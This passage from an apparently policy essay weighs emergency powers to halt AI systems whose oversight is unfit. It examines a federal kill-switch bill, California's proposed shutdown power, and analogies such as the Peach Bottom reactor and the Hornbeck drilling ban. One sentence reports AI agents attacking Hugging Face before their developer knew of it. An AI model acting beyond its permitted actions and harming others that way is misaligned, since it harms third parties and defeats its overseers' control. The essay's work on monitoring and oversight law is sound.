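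The bill is stronger on what the Secretary may order. The action ordered must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. After an order, the company must preserve the model and its records, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied, which government auditors then check.

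A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and not answering counts as a refusal. The order stays in force throughout. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling. A company that disobeys an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. One that only just meets the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could hardly afford to resist, though the largest developers might be able to absorb the fine.

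The bill doesn't specify what a company must prove to have an order lifted, who decides, or when an order expires. The Secretary who imposed the halt would presumably decide when to end it, with no standard to apply. Philadelphia Electric, by contrast, knew that it needed an approved plan to restart.

By early October the bill had cosponsors from both parties, and the House had held no recorded vote on it, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9917* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

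### California's emergency shutdown proposal

On 18 November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released an expert panel's recommendations, which he presented as a blueprint for state legislation. The recommendations, which are not yet law, include having independent auditors test models and letting state officials order the immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous. Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

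California's trigger could apply earlier than the federal bill's, because officials wouldn't have to count deaths or damage. It also lets a company solve the problem itself first, which should keep emergency orders rare. But "refuses" describes a company that knows what is happening and won't act. OpenAI didn't yet know that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own, so it hadn't refused to stop them. Legislators could close this gap by treating a company as having refused if it can't show within a few hours that someone competent is overseeing the system.

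Such a rule would also let the state act solely on the grounds that oversight is unfit. An official could ask who is watching the system and whether the monitors are working, and would take no further action if the answers were satisfactory. The legislation would still need to settle who reviews a shutdown order and what a company must show before it can restart the system.

### Hornbeck and the danger of blanket orders

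The main legal warning against broad halts comes from a case about oil drilling. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which served the industry, sued. Within a month, a federal district court blocked what it called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The court objected that the department had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

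The department withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but Perez explains that an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2013 because the injunction had covered only the first ban. Meanwhile, rigs had left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites an estimate of about 60,000 lost jobs on the Gulf Coast, although the ban's effects must be hard to separate from the oil spill's.

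Hornbeck's case is often a fair analogy for AI systems with unfit overseers, because overseers' fitness varies between deployers. Suppose 500 hospitals use the same triage system, and an authority learns that ten of them have no trained overseers at night, but not which ten. Halting the system everywhere would also deprive 490 hospitals that had done nothing wrong of its use. If inspectors can visit 20 hospitals a day, checking all 500 first would take 25 days.

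The authority can do better by ordering every hospital to show within 72 hours that it has a fit, authorised overseer on each shift, and halting the system only where a hospital can't. This puts the burden of proof on the people who hold the rotas and training records, as the NRC did with Philadelphia Electric. It also answers the court's objection in Hornbeck, because each halt rests on evidence about that hospital. Some patients remain at risk during the 72 hours, so the authority should allow less time for a system that can do worse damage.

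A broad halt is easier to justify when the developer is unfit than when a single deployer is. If a developer's monitors fail, they fail for every user at once, so the authority doesn't need to assume that other deployers have the same problem. Grounding the 737 MAX was reasonable for a similar reason, because every aircraft had the same software.

### Other limits on the power to halt

Events in 2026 have made political misuse a more serious worry. In August a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism in the dispute over military uses. That finding concerned different orders, so it doesn't show that the June directive was also retaliation. But the government kept the directive and its legal basis secret, so outsiders couldn't rule out retaliation.

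A law could reduce the risk by requiring the authority to publish its reasons within a day or two, leaving out details that would help attackers. Who decides also matters. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the decision to one member of the president's cabinet, who must consult two other senior officials but doesn't need their agreement. At Peach Bottom, several commissioners voted on the restart, and the one with a past tie to the company stood aside. A commission would be too slow for the first order, but it could review the order afterwards and decide whether the system may restart.

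Unfit oversight may be harder to abuse than general danger as a ground for stopping an AI system, because a developer can disprove false claims about its oversight. An official who dislikes a developer can always call its model dangerous, and the dispute may last for months. But if the official claims that nobody is monitoring the model, the developer can produce the monitors and their records the same day. This advantage disappears if the law refers to "adequate oversight" without defining what is adequate.

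Halting an AI system also deprives people of its services. When Peach Bottom closed, the company bought electricity elsewhere, but some users of an AI model may have no substitute. TechRepublic reports that businesses that depend on frontier models are worried about the proposed shutdown power. An authority should therefore choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger. It can first have an unfit overseer replaced, then limit what the system may do, and halt the system only if neither is enough.

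Car regulation offers an example of an order milder than a halt. In December 2023 the US road-safety regulator had about two million Teslas recalled because of driver inattention. Perez points out that no car left the road, because Tesla sent them all a software update with more driver alerts and restrictions. A halt would have inconvenienced about two million owners, many of whom were presumably paying attention. But milder measures can fail, so the authority should say when it will check the result and what it will do if overseers still aren't watching.

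Slow courts can cause harm whether they review an order before or after it takes effect. If an authority needs a judge's permission first, a fast-moving system may finish doing damage before the hearing. According to Perez, for example, an ordinary workplace inspector in the United States who finds an imminent danger can only warn people and recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court, whereas a mine inspector can order an untrained miner out on the spot. If review comes after the order, a company that did nothing wrong may lose weeks of business before it gets a hearing.

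Time limits can help with the second problem. The US Clean Air Act lets the environmental regulator issue an emergency order without going to court when a lawsuit isn't feasible, but the order can last no more than 60 days. That would be a long time to keep a hospital's triage system or a popular model switched off. A law on unfit oversight could make a shutdown order expire after seven days unless an independent judge or commission had heard the company and agreed to extend it.

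The authority should also write the restart conditions into the order. For example, an order might end when the deployer shows that two authorised overseers are on every shift and that one of them has stopped the system in a timed drill. Philadelphia Electric spent more than a year finding out what kind of plan the NRC would accept. That delay may be tolerable for a reactor, but it would be hard to justify for a hospital that only needs to train four nurses.

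An authority can use these powers only if it learns that oversight has failed. The NRC had inspected Peach Bottom for years but needed a tip to discover how widespread the sleeping was. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence that an order must be based on. For unfit oversight, that evidence would include rotas, monitoring logs and the results of tests with planted errors. Employees who report a sleeping colleague or a broken monitor to the authority would also need protection, because the logs may not show that a monitor wasn't running.
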